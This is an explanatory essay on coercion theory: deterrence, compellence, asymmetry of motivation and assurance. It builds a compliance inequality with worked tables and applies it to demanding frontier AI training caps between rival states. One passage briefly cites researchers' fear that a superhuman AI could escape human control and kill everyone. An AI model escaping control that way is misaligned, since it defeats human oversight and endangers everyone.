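# Can threats move a rival that regards an issue as existential? Coercion, unequal motivation and arms control

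## Coercion, motivation and existential stakes

In international politics, coercion means getting another actor to do what the coercer wants by threatening harm if it refuses. A hard case is a demand that a state stop a programme it thinks it needs to survive. The United States has made such demands of Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea over nuclear weapons. The target government has to weigh what the coercer will do if the programme continues against the dangers it may face later if the programme stops. Scholars have long disagreed about whether a threat can persuade the target to stop, especially when the target cares more about the outcome than the coercer does. The answer bears on the newer question of whether the United States and China could pressure each other into limits on artificial intelligence.

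The coercer is the state that makes the threat, and the target is the state that receives it. Deterrence is coercion that aims to prevent the target from taking an action. The Western garrison in Cold War Berlin was a deterrent because Soviet forces could not advance into the city without fighting it. Compellence is coercion that aims to make the target stop, undo or begin something. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. They withdrew after President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they did.

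Brute force is taking or destroying something without the target's consent. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrates how coercion differs with the example of an arrest in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). A policeman can disable a man with blows, but to make him walk to jail the policeman needs a hold that hurts until the man walks. Coercion therefore requires the target's cooperation, however reluctant. Tami Davis Biddle reports in *Coercion Theory* (2020) that military officers dislike this idea because they believe in fighting enemies, not bargaining with them.

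Threats also differ in the kind of harm threatened. Punishment means threatening to hurt the target, for example by bombing its power stations unless it stops enriching uranium. Denial means threatening to make the target's effort fail, for example by destroying every enrichment plant as soon as it is finished. Denial is close to brute force, which would be actually bombing the plant, but it is still coercion because the threat is meant to make the target give up building.

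### Why compellence is harder than deterrence

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, proposed the word "compellence" and gave several reasons for thinking it harder than deterrence. One is that the coercer has to move. A driver who wants to deter can park across the road and wait, leaving the other driver to decide whether to collide. To make a parked driver clear the road, the coercer must drive at him so fast that only the parked driver can prevent a crash.

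Deterrent punishment comes only if the target acts, but compellent punishment tends to continue until the target gives in, because often the only way to become committed to an action is to start it. The coercer must be able to bear its own campaign for as long as that takes. A tripwire can threaten destruction out of all proportion to what it protects, because nothing explodes if the threat works. But nobody quite believes a man who threatens to throw a large bomb unless someone moves, and once he has thrown it, the damage is done.

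Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the target time to comply but not so much time that it has no need to. The demand is vaguer than in deterrence, because "stop where you are" is clear but "go back" does not specify how far. The accompanying assurance is vaguer too. Every coercive threat implies that the target will escape harm if it complies, and a deterrer confirms this each day it does not shoot. A compeller who says "move back a mile" has to convince the target that it will not then demand a second mile, with little evidence to offer beyond a record of keeping its word. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) builds a theory on this difficulty, which he calls the assurance dilemma because steps that make a threat more believable make the accompanying promise less believable.

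Schelling thought that a demand to halt a running programme had much of the character of compellence, because the coercer must take the initiative and the target must change what it is doing, even though the demand resembles deterrence in requiring only inaction. He wrote that deciding how much to demand is easy when the activity is discrete and well defined, such as flights by spy planes, and hard when it is complex and difficult to observe. A nuclear or AI programme is closer to the hard case, because it has many parts, some with civilian uses. The programme must also stay stopped, and when compliance means sustained good behaviour, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can renew.

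Deterrence and compellence overlap in practice. Tony Pfaff of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 served both to keep out further missiles and to press for the removal of those already there. He adds that a state unhappy with the status quo may see a deterrent threat as compellent, since it forces that state to accept an arrangement it wants to change.

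### Asymmetry of motivation

Military superiority does not settle these contests. George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), a study of seven American attempts, observe that a weaker state may care so much about what it has at stake that it refuses to back down and calls the stronger state's bluff. Asymmetry of motivation is the difference in how strongly two states are motivated on an issue. For George and Simons, motivation includes what each side thinks it has at stake, how important it considers those interests, and what costs and risks it will accept for them. The research organisation CNA, in a 2021 study of North Korea, finds that weaker powers often have more at stake than the dominant power in their disputes.

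The coercer's demand affects the balance of motivation between the two sides. George and Simons distinguish demands that the target stop short of its goal, that it undo what it has done, and that it change its government. A more ambitious demand gives the target more reason to resist and is more likely to go beyond the coercer's vital interests.

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why nobody can infer a government's motivation from what it says. He imagines two states that must divide 100 dollars, with a war costing each of them 20. At even odds of victory, each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each at least 30. If we change the example so that one state cares enough about the issue to count the cost of the same war as only 5, that state will fight rather than accept less than 45. A rival that still believes the other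 state's cost is 20 will offer 30, which leads to a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

Fearon argues that if a government can get a better offer by announcing that it is willing to fight, and faces no penalty for doing so, it will make the announcement whether or not it is true. The rival therefore learns nothing, and the risk of war does not change. Governments also sometimes have reason to hide their resolve, for instance to avoid looking like the aggressor. A rival can learn from an announcement only if making it carries a burden or risk that an irresolute government might not accept. Fearon lists five ways to create one: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and making it politically damaging at home to back down.

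Outsiders have to infer a state's stakes from the losses it accepts, and the inference is unreliable. A government may endure years of sanctions because the programme matters to it, because it expects further demands once it yields, or because its leaders fear a coup. The reasoning can also easily become circular. George and Simons warn against explaining a failed threat, after the event, by saying that the punishment was not potent enough. Saying that the target cared more is also circular if the only evidence is that the target held out. Evidence from before the threat helps, as do records of what leaders told each other in private. Such records are rare, though Pauly could draw on tape recordings of high-level meetings in Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

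### Three meanings of "existential"

A government regards an issue as existential when it believes that losing would end the state, the regime or its people. It weighs a threat differently depending on which of these outcomes it fears.

Phil Haun, in *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015), argues that a state which can still resist will reject demands for its homeland territory or for control of its foreign policy, because no credible threat can persuade it to agree to its own demise. From 1992 to 1995 the Bosnian Serbs refused every peace deal that required them to cede territory. They conceded their western lands only after a ground offensive backed by NATO aircraft had taken them. Some states have given in to threats, though Haun calls such cases rare. Germany used threats to take homeland territory from Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union did the same to the Baltic states.

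A state that gives up a weapons programme still exists afterwards but is less able to defend itself. Its government has to weigh the risk of being destroyed later against the risk of being destroyed now, and a severe enough threat could in principle persuade it to comply. Haun's argument therefore applies more strongly to demands that would themselves end the state's independence than to demands that would leave it vulnerable.

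When a regime is at risk, its leaders consider whether they will stay in power, and how they concede can matter as much as what they concede. In February 1991, on the eve of the ground war over Kuwait, Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet-brokered plan that gave his army 21 days to leave. President Bush responded with a 48-hour ultimatum, which would have meant abandoning the army's heavy weapons, and Saddam fought. Haun attributes the refusal partly to Iraq's exposed southern border and partly to fear that a humiliating retreat would set off unrest at home. He takes the Shia and Kurdish revolt after the war as a sign that this fear was justified, but the revolt followed a crushing defeat, so it is poor evidence of what a concession would have done.

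The same concern can also make a deal possible. Haun notes that some leaders first resist and provoke a limited attack to show domestic rivals their resolve, then give way. Coercion also depends on whether the pain reaches the people who decide. Schelling observed that the bombs of 1940 might terrify Londoners, but for Churchill and his government they were a cause of inefficiency, and the fear of a few casualties was not going to coerce him.

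Some AI researchers fear that a system far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, whichever country built it. A government that believed this would have its own reason to stop developing such systems if its rivals stopped too. On Schelling's account, coercion is possible when complying would hurt the target less than the threatened harm. A joint halt might not hurt the target at all, or might leave it safer, so threats would be needed mainly to deter cheating.

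All of that depends on the target sharing the belief. A government that expects a rival to use the same technology to dominate it will see the survival of the state at stake, and may regard stopping as the greater danger. Similarly, the forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account of why rational states fight to a race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability, and concludes that the race carries a significant risk of pre-emptive war. If only the coercer believes in the common danger, it may be the more motivated side, but the target will see no reason to stop apart from the threat.

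### What counts as success

A target that changes course may comply fully or partly, suspend the programme for a time, or comply and later renege. Scholars differ on which of these outcomes count as success. Pauly counts a partial concession as successful coercion because the target changed its behaviour. Haun counts a success only if the United States achieved the core objectives it had set beforehand, and a failure whenever it abandoned coercion for brute force. Partly because of such differences, published success rates for American threats range from 18 to 31 percent.

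Iran in 2003 shows that whether a threat counts as a success can depend on the rule used to judge it. Iran scaled back its work on a nuclear weapon after the American invasion of Iraq, and Pauly credits the military threat, though he also reports that the programme moved underground and into more deniable pursuits. The threat succeeded by his rule, but by Haun's the verdict would depend on whether Washington's core aim was to end the weapons work or to end Iran's ability to resume it. North Korea, under decades of pressure, has taken what CNA describes as limited and reversible steps. These are compliance of a sort, but North Korea still has its weapons.

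Delay should be assessed separately, because its value depends on how the coercer uses the time. The 2015 agreement with Iran, which pressure helped to bring about, slowed and capped the country's nuclear programme without abolishing it. Either side can start to undo such an agreement. The United States withdrew from this one in 2018, before Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits.

Calling a threat successful also implies that the target would have behaved differently without it. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons after years of outside pressure, but Pauly finds that the apartheid government's unwillingness to hand them to a Black-majority successor is enough to explain the decision. Conversely, tallies understate what a sincere threat can do if they count as failures cases in which the coercer did not want its threat to work. According to Haun, the White House feared in January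 1991 that Saddam would give in and keep his army, and in 2002 the younger President Bush counted on his demands failing so that he could justify a war he had already decided on.

### Frontier AI training and training caps

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, and gradually changing those settings to improve the output. Further rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. Training can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months, and engineers measure it by the total number of arithmetic operations. A training cap is an agreed limit on the computing power or capability of new frontier models. It could forbid any training run above a set number of operations,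 or any new model that performs above a set level on agreed tests. Existing models could stay in use in either case. Operations are easier to count, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed number would become a looser limit every year. A capability limit tracks the danger more closely, but developers cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained it. Demanding a cap from a country whose developers are already training such models is compellence, and the country would have to keep complying for as long as the cap lasted.

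## When a threat outweighs what the target would lose

Schelling requires that complying hurt the target less than the threatened harm would. Writing this as an inequality makes it easier to see what could make one side outweigh the other.

### The compliance condition

Suppose a coercer demands that a target give up a weapons programme. V is everything the target would lose by complying, including the security and prestige it expected from the programme. C is the harm the threatened punishment would do to the target, and p is the chance that the coercer carries it out if the target refuses. B is the value to the target of any inducement for complying, such as trade or aid. d is the chance that the coercer destroys the programme if the target refuses.

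Complying costs the target V and brings it B, a net loss of V − B. Defying brings an average loss of pC from punishment and dV from destruction. The target complies if V − B is no greater than pC + dV. Rearranging gives the compliance condition:

pC + B ≥ (1 − d)V

The left side is the expected punishment plus the inducement, and the right side is the part of the programme's value that the target can expect to keep by defying the threat.

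This is a simplification. It treats the target as a single actor that cares only about average outcomes and has no third option, such as attacking first. It also assumes that the coercer will leave a compliant target alone and that giving in will not invite demands from others. Targets often have reason to doubt both of these last assumptions.

The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| V | C | p | B | d | pC + B | (1 − d)V | Target |
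|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 | complies |
| 60 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60 | defies |
| 60 | 100 | 0.5 | 15 | 0 | 65 | 60 | complies |
| 60 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 50 | 45 | complies |
| 120 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 120 | defies |
| 120 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 100 | 90 | complies |
| 80 (smaller demand) | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 | complies |

When V is 60, threatening a punishment of 100 works if the target thinks the punishment is 70 percent likely, but fails at 50 percent. At 50 percent, the threat would work if the coercer added a modest inducement, or if the target had a one-in-four chance of losing the programme anyway. When V is 120, the same threat fails even if the target is certain the punishment will come, so making it more believable cannot help. The coercer must instead make the programme less worth defending, ask for less, offer more,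 or find a worse punishment.

When an issue is existential, the coercer may have no punishment worse than what the target fears will follow from complying. Suppose the worst outcome for a government is being destroyed, a loss of D, and the coercer threatens to destroy it. If giving up the programme would raise the chance of being destroyed later by q, then the expected loss from complying, V, is qD and the threatened harm, C, is D. Without inducements or denial, the condition reduces to p ≥ q. A government that thinks disarming adds 30 percentage points to its risk of being overrun some day will comply if it thinks defiance carries at least a 30 percent chance of being overrun now. Sanctions that do a tenth as much harm as destruction will not make this government comply, even if they are certain. A leader who expects to be out of office before the later danger arrives may give it less weight.

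If meeting the demand would end the state, q is 1 and only a threat of certain destruction could work. In *On Death Ground*, Haun (2010) also considers such demands hopeless while the target can still resist. He therefore points out that a great power cannot obtain as much by coercion as by brute force, although coercion usually takes fewer resources.

### Where the coercer's own stake comes in

The inequality compares the target's own stake with the punishment and leaves out how much the coercer cares about the programme. In the first row of the table, the target complies if it believes the punishment is 70 percent likely, whether the coercer sees the programme as a mortal danger or a nuisance. A threat can therefore succeed against a state that cares more than the coercer does.

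The coercer's motivation matters because it affects p. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes a game in which the victim chooses whether to resist or comply and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. Once the victim has resisted, the threatener usually loses something by punishing, so the threat is a little implausible from the start. A coercer with a great deal at stake is more likely to accept that loss, but one with little at stake may accept it too if the loss is small. For example, a state that would gain 10 and lose 5 by bombing a defiant target will bomb, while a state that would gain 80 but expects to lose 500 in a nuclear reply will not, even though it has more at stake.

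Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably to punish, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear irrational (or, as he says of Hitler, actually be so). All four raise p without making the threatener care more about the issue. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff*, Schelling argues that how much the punishment would also hurt the coercer need not make a critical difference if the target believes the threat, as when a pedestrian stops a truck by walking in front of it. He also suggests, very tentatively, that threats to defend one's homeland are credible without effort, while threats about anything abroad have to be made credible. On that view, a threat meant to make another country end a programme on its own soil would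 have to be made credible, unless the coercer sees the programme as a danger to its own territory.

*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) separates two effects of mobilising troops, one of the costly signals on Fearon's list. Mobilising costs money whether or not a war follows. It also improves the coercer's chances if it fights, which makes fighting more attractive to it. In the compliance condition, the deployment can raise p, and it can also raise d if the troops or aircraft could destroy the programme.

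### George's case for asymmetry of motivation

George and Simons give the two sides' relative stakes a much larger role. They list eight conditions that they think make a threat more likely to work, and they consider four especially important. The target believes the coercer is the more highly motivated side, feels a sense of urgency and fears unacceptable escalation, and the terms for settling the crisis are clear. The other four are a clear objective, a strongly motivated coercer, strong leadership, and political support at home and abroad. Of their seven cases, the Laos crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis were the only clear successes and the only ones that clearly met all four of the especially important conditions. No other case clearly met more than one of them.

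The match is striking, but there are only seven cases, all American, and the scholars already knew how each crisis had ended when they judged what the target had believed. The four conditions also occurred together in the two successes, so we cannot tell from these cases how much asymmetry of motivation contributed by itself. George and Simons do not call any of the conditions sufficient.

Their practical advice is sounder, because it does not depend on comparing two governments' feelings. They argue that a coercer can create a favourable asymmetry by demanding only what its own vital interests require, leaving the target's vital interests alone, and offering an inducement. A smaller demand lowers V and an inducement raises B, so both help even if the target still cares more than the coercer. President Kennedy used both. In Laos he gave up the aim of a pro-Western government, accepted a neutral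 one, and offered to withdraw the American military mission if the Communist states reciprocated. Over Cuba he demanded the removal of the missiles but left Castro in power.

North Vietnam's behaviour gives the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. In 1961 Hanoi could accept the modest American terms in Laos because they did not touch its main goal of unifying Vietnam. In 1965 President Johnson's demands threatened that goal, and Hanoi resisted. The coercer and the target were the same, but Hanoi had much more to lose. But Johnson's demands were also less clear than those of 1961, and China, which encouraged Hanoi to hold out, had replaced the Soviet Union as its most influential backer.

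An inducement can also backfire, because the target may take it as a sign that the coercer does not want to fight. When Kennedy first signalled that he would settle for less in Laos, the Communist governments rejected his proposal and their Laotian allies launched a new offensive. During the missile crisis he held back concessions until he had shown that he was prepared to use force. If B rises from 0 to 15 but the target's estimate of p falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the left side of the condition falls from 50 to 45, because the offer weakens the threat by more than it adds.

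A coercer cannot always shrink its demands either. Fearon doubts that many issues are indivisible by nature, since governments can add payments, link one dispute to another or take turns. The quarrel over who should inherit the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War, could in principle have ended with two kings alternating, but nobody could have won domestic support for that arrangement. He concludes that when an issue is indivisible, domestic politics is usually the cause. A coercer may therefore be unable to reduce V by as much as it calculates it must.

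Japan's refusal in 1941 is harder to explain by the coercer's lack of motivation. The United States demanded that Japan leave China and give up its ambitions in the region, and from late July it cut off the oil on which the Japanese military depended. Tokyo had no reason to suspect a bluff, because the punishment had already begun. It refused because the demand was so large, and then it attacked, a third option that the compliance condition leaves out. If a coercer makes defiance intolerable when compliance is also intolerable, the target may prefer to start the war itself. George and Simons count this among the main risks of an ultimatum.

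The claim that the more motivated side prevails is therefore wrong as a general rule. A less motivated coercer can succeed, as Germany did in 1938 when it extracted homeland territory from Czechoslovakia, which surely had more at stake. The punishment Germany threatened was severe enough, and likely enough, to outweigh a very large V. A highly motivated coercer may also fail if it demands too much. Comparing motivations is most useful for estimating p when carrying out the threat would also hurt the coercer and the target is unsure whether the coercer will do it.

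### Threats that endanger both sides

The two sides' stakes do compete directly when the punishment would be a disaster for both. In a nuclear crisis, a government can hardly claim that it will deliberately start a war that would destroy its own country. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* that it can instead take steps, such as moving forces close together or putting them on alert, that create some chance of a war neither side wants, and let the danger grow until one of them gives way. He called this a competition in risk-taking.

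A government that would lose D in a disaster and V, its stake, by backing down will stand firm only while the chance of disaster is below V/D. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the target's stake is 120 and the coercer's is 60. The target will run a risk of up to 12 percent and the coercer only 6, so the coercer should give way first. Under these assumptions, George's asymmetry of motivation decides the outcome. But if the coercer would lose only 300 in a disaster, its limit rises to 20 percent and it can outlast a target that cares twice as much. The outcome depends on each side's stake relative to the harm it faces. Fearon defines his cost terms in the same way, so that a war's cost to a state is large if the fighting would be destructive or if the state has little to gain by winning.

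Schelling's idea explains how a threat that no one would carry out on purpose can still have a p above zero. It works less well as a prediction of who will back down. It requires a risk that is partly beyond the leaders' control, and leaders in real crises work hard to stay in control. Kennedy deliberately slowed events in October 1962 to give diplomacy time, even as his forces prepared for an invasion. Neither side knows how much risk the other will accept, and both have reason to exaggerate how much they would accept themselves. Leaders also differ in temperament, and some will accept dangers that others with the same stake would not, so the side with more to lose may still be the one that backs down.

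The contest of risk also assumes that both sides are exposed to disaster. When a great power can bomb a weak state without much fear of retaliation, it has no shared disaster to avoid. The question is again whether it is willing to accept the lesser harms of punishing, including casualties and political trouble at home.

### Denial and the limits of punishment

Pape argues in *Coercion and Military Strategy* that punishment rarely works in conventional conflicts because states will endure a great deal to avoid losing. He thinks a coercer does better with denial, which undermines the opponent's confidence in its military strategy so that it expects to lose what it is fighting for even if it holds out. In the compliance condition, punishment works through pC and denial through d.

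Denial should matter most when stakes are high, because it threatens the thing the target cares about. If C is 100, raising the chance of punishment by 0.1 adds 10 to the left side whatever V is. Raising d by 0.1 takes 6 off the right side when V is 60 and 12 when V is 120. If the target is sure to lose the programme anyway, (1 − d)V is zero and it has nothing to gain by defying. The Bosnian Serbs were close to that point when they conceded land that an offensive had already taken.

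Pape makes an exception for nuclear weapons because the harm they can do has no practical limit. Even a small chance of such harm can outweigh the target's stake. For example, a 2 percent chance of a punishment of 10,000 is an expected loss of 200, which exceeds a stake of 120. This fits with Schelling's contest of risk. Against another nuclear power, though, the coercer faces comparable harm, which keeps the probability of punishment small.

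Pape developed the argument for conventional conflicts, in which one side tries to defeat the other's military strategy. It is harder to apply to a weapons programme, because the target can rebuild. Bombs may wreck an enrichment hall or a data centre but leave alive the people who know how to replace it. If an attack has an even chance of destroying a programme and the target can later recover half of what it lost, the effective value of d is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With V at 120, that lowers the right side to 90. But a state that expects to be bombed may decide that it needs the weapon more. If V therefore rises to 160, the right side returns to 0.75 × 160 = 120, which cancels the effect of the threat of denial.

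A coercer that could permanently destroy the programme without much harm to itself would have little reason to bargain over it. Threats of denial are therefore most useful when an attack would probably do lasting damage but would hurt the coercer enough that it would rather have the target's agreement.

### What each side cannot see

The calculation so far has treated V, C, p and d as known. In a real dispute, the target knows its own stake better than the coercer does, and the coercer knows more about its own willingness and ability to strike. Fearon's account of why neither side can simply tell the other the truth helps explain how a threat may fail even when some settlement would have suited both.

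Fearon's analysis covers disagreements about strength as well as about resolve. In his example of the 100 dollars, if each state is certain that it would win, each expects 100 − 20 = 80 from fighting, and no division can give both 80. Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances, so they must disagree because one knows something the other does not, such as the existence of a new weapon or how long its population would support a war. A state often cannot prove what it knows without giving away the advantage. For example, if a coercer demonstrated that it had found a way to reach a buried plant, it would help the target protect the plant.

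Because the coercer does not know V, it has to guess how much to demand. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models this as an ultimatum in which the coercer makes a demand and the target either accepts it or fights. The model surprisingly implies that threats should succeed more often against targets that the coercer believes to be resolved. To see why, suppose the expected punishment is 70. A resolved target would lose 120 by meeting the full demand and 60 by meeting half of it, while an irresolute target would lose 60 and 30. Only the irresolute target accepts the full demand, but both accept half. The coercer gains 100 from full compliance and 50 from half, and loses 20 if the target refuses.

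If the coercer thinks the target is as likely to be resolved as not, the full demand is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 on average. Demanding half always succeeds and yields 50, so the coercer does that. If it thinks the chance of a resolved target is only 0.3, the full demand is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, so it demands everything and fails three times in ten. Greater military strength can have the same effect. If the coercer expects to gain 10 from fighting instead of losing 20, the full demand is worth 55 even at equal odds, so it makes that demand and fails half the time. Sechser therefore expects powerful states to make riskier demands, so they may be no more likely than weaker states to win without a fight.

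Sechser illustrates the problem with Finland. In 1939 Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. His negotiators once tried to find Finland's limit by pointing at a map and repeatedly asking whether the Finns might give up this island. The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to go along with it. Stalin believed that Finland would not dare to fight and moved little from his original terms. When the Finns refused them, he invaded, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in a little over three months. Finland ended up ceding more than he had first demanded. Sechser concludes that each side held out for too much.

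The ultimatum model leaves out counteroffers, which both governments made in 1939, and Sechser acknowledges that bargaining models can be very sensitive to such rules. The point that coercers choose their demands is more robust. It means that the easy successes in the historical record may include many cases where a coercer asked a determined target for very little.

Uncertainty can also prevent a crisis. Zagare and Kilgour, in *Modeling threats and promises*, analyse the Munich crisis of 1938 as a game in which one side combines a threat with an offer. In their model, all-out conflict is possible only if the players are unsure of each other's preferences. But when they are unsure, there is also always an equilibrium in which nobody tries to overturn the status quo. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A challenger that cannot tell how strongly its opponent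 would react may press too far or decide not to start.

A target that understands the threat perfectly will still refuse to comply if V is too large, as Japan did, so private information does not explain every failure. Fearon's proof that some acceptable bargain exists also assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states. He doubts that many leaders have enjoyed it, but names Hitler as a possible exception.

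### Whether leaders calculate this way

The inequality is useful even if governments never write it down, as long as targets become more likely to comply as the expected punishment grows and less likely as their stake grows. Still, George and Simons, who build an abstract model from similar variables, think it may be impossible to measure those variables well enough to predict what will happen in a particular crisis. Ellsberg came to a similar view. Because the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, he called the answer to successful blackmail an art outside the scope of logic.

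The gains and losses that matter are those of whoever makes the decision. An embargo that does 100 units of harm to a country may do only 20 to its leader, and he may value the weapons for reasons his citizens don't share. *Optimal Compellence* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023) models this gap. The leader gets some private benefit from defiance, such as prestige or firmer control over a restive population. Unlike the citizens, he knows whether the coercer would exploit the country if it disarmed. The coercer can target the elite directly, for example by freezing its money, or impose hardship on everyone in the hope of an uprising.

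In the model, applying both kinds of pressure at full strength is a mistake. Once the leader is suffering too, he has less private reason to hold out, so citizens are more willing to trust him when he does. The German bombing of London seemed at first to be turning the poor against the rich. A member of the wartime government recorded bitterness in the East End and reports that people had booed the King and Queen. Then bombs fell on Buckingham Palace and the wealthier districts, and the mood changed. The model probably overstates how well leaders know the coercer's intentions, but it shows why inflicting more total pain may not make a leader more likely to give in.

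Coercers often assume that an opponent reasons as they do. In 1965 Johnson was privately confident that Ho Chi Minh could not resist the inducement Johnson had just offered in public. Some American officials expected Saddam Hussein to look for a compromise once the threat of war over Kuwait became credible. Kennedy got better advice from people who had studied Soviet behaviour. They told him that old Bolshevik doctrine approved of retreating from overwhelming danger, and he judged correctly that Khrushchev could do so. George and Simons conclude that a policy-maker needs a model of the particular opponent rather than a generic rational one. Arquilla and Davis (1992), in *Extended Deterrence, Compellence and the "Old World Order"*, took this approach to four crises that threatened British or American interests. They tested whether the key decision-makers showed limited rationality and whether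 they approached risk step by step or by focusing on a goal. A step-by-step leader may halt when the next move looks dangerous, while a leader fixed on his goal may regard the same danger as one he has already accepted.

Psychology can also change the quantities. Many people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, which would make V weigh more heavily than B. A threat can also raise V by making compliance humiliating, as it may have done for Saddam over Kuwait. Humiliation can be included in V, but the reasoning is circular unless one judges beforehand how the threat will look to the people who would have to yield. A coercer that publicly threatens a further 50 of harm, with an even chance of inflicting it, adds 25 to the left side. If the public challenge also makes complying 30 more painful for the leader, V rises by more than the threat adds, and the coercer would have done better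 not to make it.

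## Why targets refuse threats they believe

In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea used a program called WannaCry to lock the files on about 230,000 computers, and demanded $300 to $600 from each owner to unlock them. Victims could not doubt the threat, because their files were already unreadable, but a week later only about 300 had paid. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of his book, Pauly blames the low number on a lack of assurance. Victims had no reason to expect their files back if they paid, and the hackers in fact made little effort to restore them. Some owners probably had copies, so mistrust may not explain every refusal. But the case points to a gap in the compliance condition, which has so far rested on the assumption that a target which complies escapes punishment.

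Let q be the chance that the target suffers the punishment even though it complies. (The letter stood earlier for the added risk of being destroyed later; from here on it has only this new meaning.) Let L be the further loss that conceding itself brings, such as a reputation for giving way. A state that dropped a weapons programme for its own reasons would lose V but not L. Complying now costs V + L + qC − B on average, while defying still costs pC + dV, so the compliance condition becomes:

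(p − q)C + B ≥ (1 − d)V + L

The punishment now counts only to the extent that defiance makes it more likely. In the table, C is 100, V is 60, and B, d and L are zero.

| p | q | (p − q)C | V | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 70 | 60 | complies |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 50 | 60 | defies |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 45 | 60 | defies |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 65 | 60 | complies |
| 1 | 0.45 | 55 | 60 | defies |

In the third row, the coercer's threat is more believable than in the second, but the coercer is worse off because whatever raised p by 0.1 also raised q by 0.15. In the fourth row, the coercer accepts a slightly weaker threat in exchange for a much firmer promise, and the target complies. Once q exceeds 0.4, this target will refuse even if punishment for defiance is certain.

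A harsher punishment can make up for some mistrust. With p at 0.7 and q at 0.2, the target gives in if C rises to 120, which fits Pauly's view that targets become more willing to risk trusting a coercer as the threatened harm grows. But if p and q are equal, no increase in C helps. If the law punished robbery with death, for example, a robber would have no further penalty to fear for killing the victim. In the second row, an inducement of 10 would also be enough if the target were sure to get it, but a target that doubts the coercer's restraint will probably doubt its promises too. If the target sees only an even chance that the coercer will deliver, the offer has to be 20.

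### The assurance dilemma

Pauly's assurance dilemma is that a target's risk of punishment if it defies and its risk if it complies tend to rise together. A state strong enough to punish defiance can also punish a target that has complied. It could prove its restraint by giving up its weapons, but then it would have no threat left. Pauly finds that American governments focus mainly on threats. In the National Security Strategy documents published since 1987, threats outnumber coercive assurances by thirteen to one on average, though diplomats may give more assurances in private.

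The target may fear that the coercer is insincere and has already decided to attack. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. Pauly argues that even a sincere coercer may end up punishing a target that complies, because demands are entangled, several coercers are involved, or concessions reveal secrets.

Demands are entangled when a coercer attaches several of them to one punishment. Suppose a target is certain to lose 200 if an embargo stays in place, and the coercer will lift it only if the target gives up both a nuclear programme it values at 90 and its support for a foreign militia, which it values at 150. If the target meets both demands, it loses 240, more than it would under the embargo. If it gives up only the nuclear programme, it loses 90 and the embargo continues. The target therefore rejects both demands.

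Pauly proposes separating the demands. If the coercer ties half of the embargo to the nuclear programme alone, the target can give up a programme worth 90 to avoid a loss of 100. But each demand then has less pressure behind it, and half of the embargo would be too little if the programme were worth 110. People in the coercing state who care most about the militia will also object. Pauly thinks this opposition helps to make the step convincing, because a government that only wanted an excuse to punish would be unlikely to provoke it.

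A new dispute can disrupt a deal that both sides meant to keep. In 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its frozen oil revenue, which moved to accounts in Qatar. Before Iran had drawn on the money, the Iranian-backed group Hamas attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again.

When several parties can punish a target, satisfying one of them may not stop the others. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed terms of surrender with the British garrison of Fort William Henry, in colonial New York. His Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles with no pay except what they could plunder, attacked the departing column, causing dozens of casualties. Pauly describes the attack as a loss of control rather than a planned deception.

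Coercers today can lose control of allies and legislatures in the same way. Recruiting more states to an embargo raises C, but a member that wants more than the others may keep punishing the target after the others are satisfied. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia, which made it harder for him to offer relief in a bargain. Pauly proposes compensating these "spoilers" or keeping them out of the talks until the deal is done. Allies that want less than the coercer does reassure the target, because they will probably keep to the agreement even if the coercer breaks it.

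Concessions can also reveal secrets. A target that admits to one hidden laboratory may convince the coercer that there are others, and the coercer may then raise its demands or give up on bargaining. The coercer cannot rule this out beforehand, because it does not know how it will react to what it learns. Pauly therefore advises the coercer to tell the target what it already knows, since the target loses little by admitting what the coercer can already prove. The coercer may be reluctant to do this, because it could expose an informant and would also show the target which of its secrets are safe.

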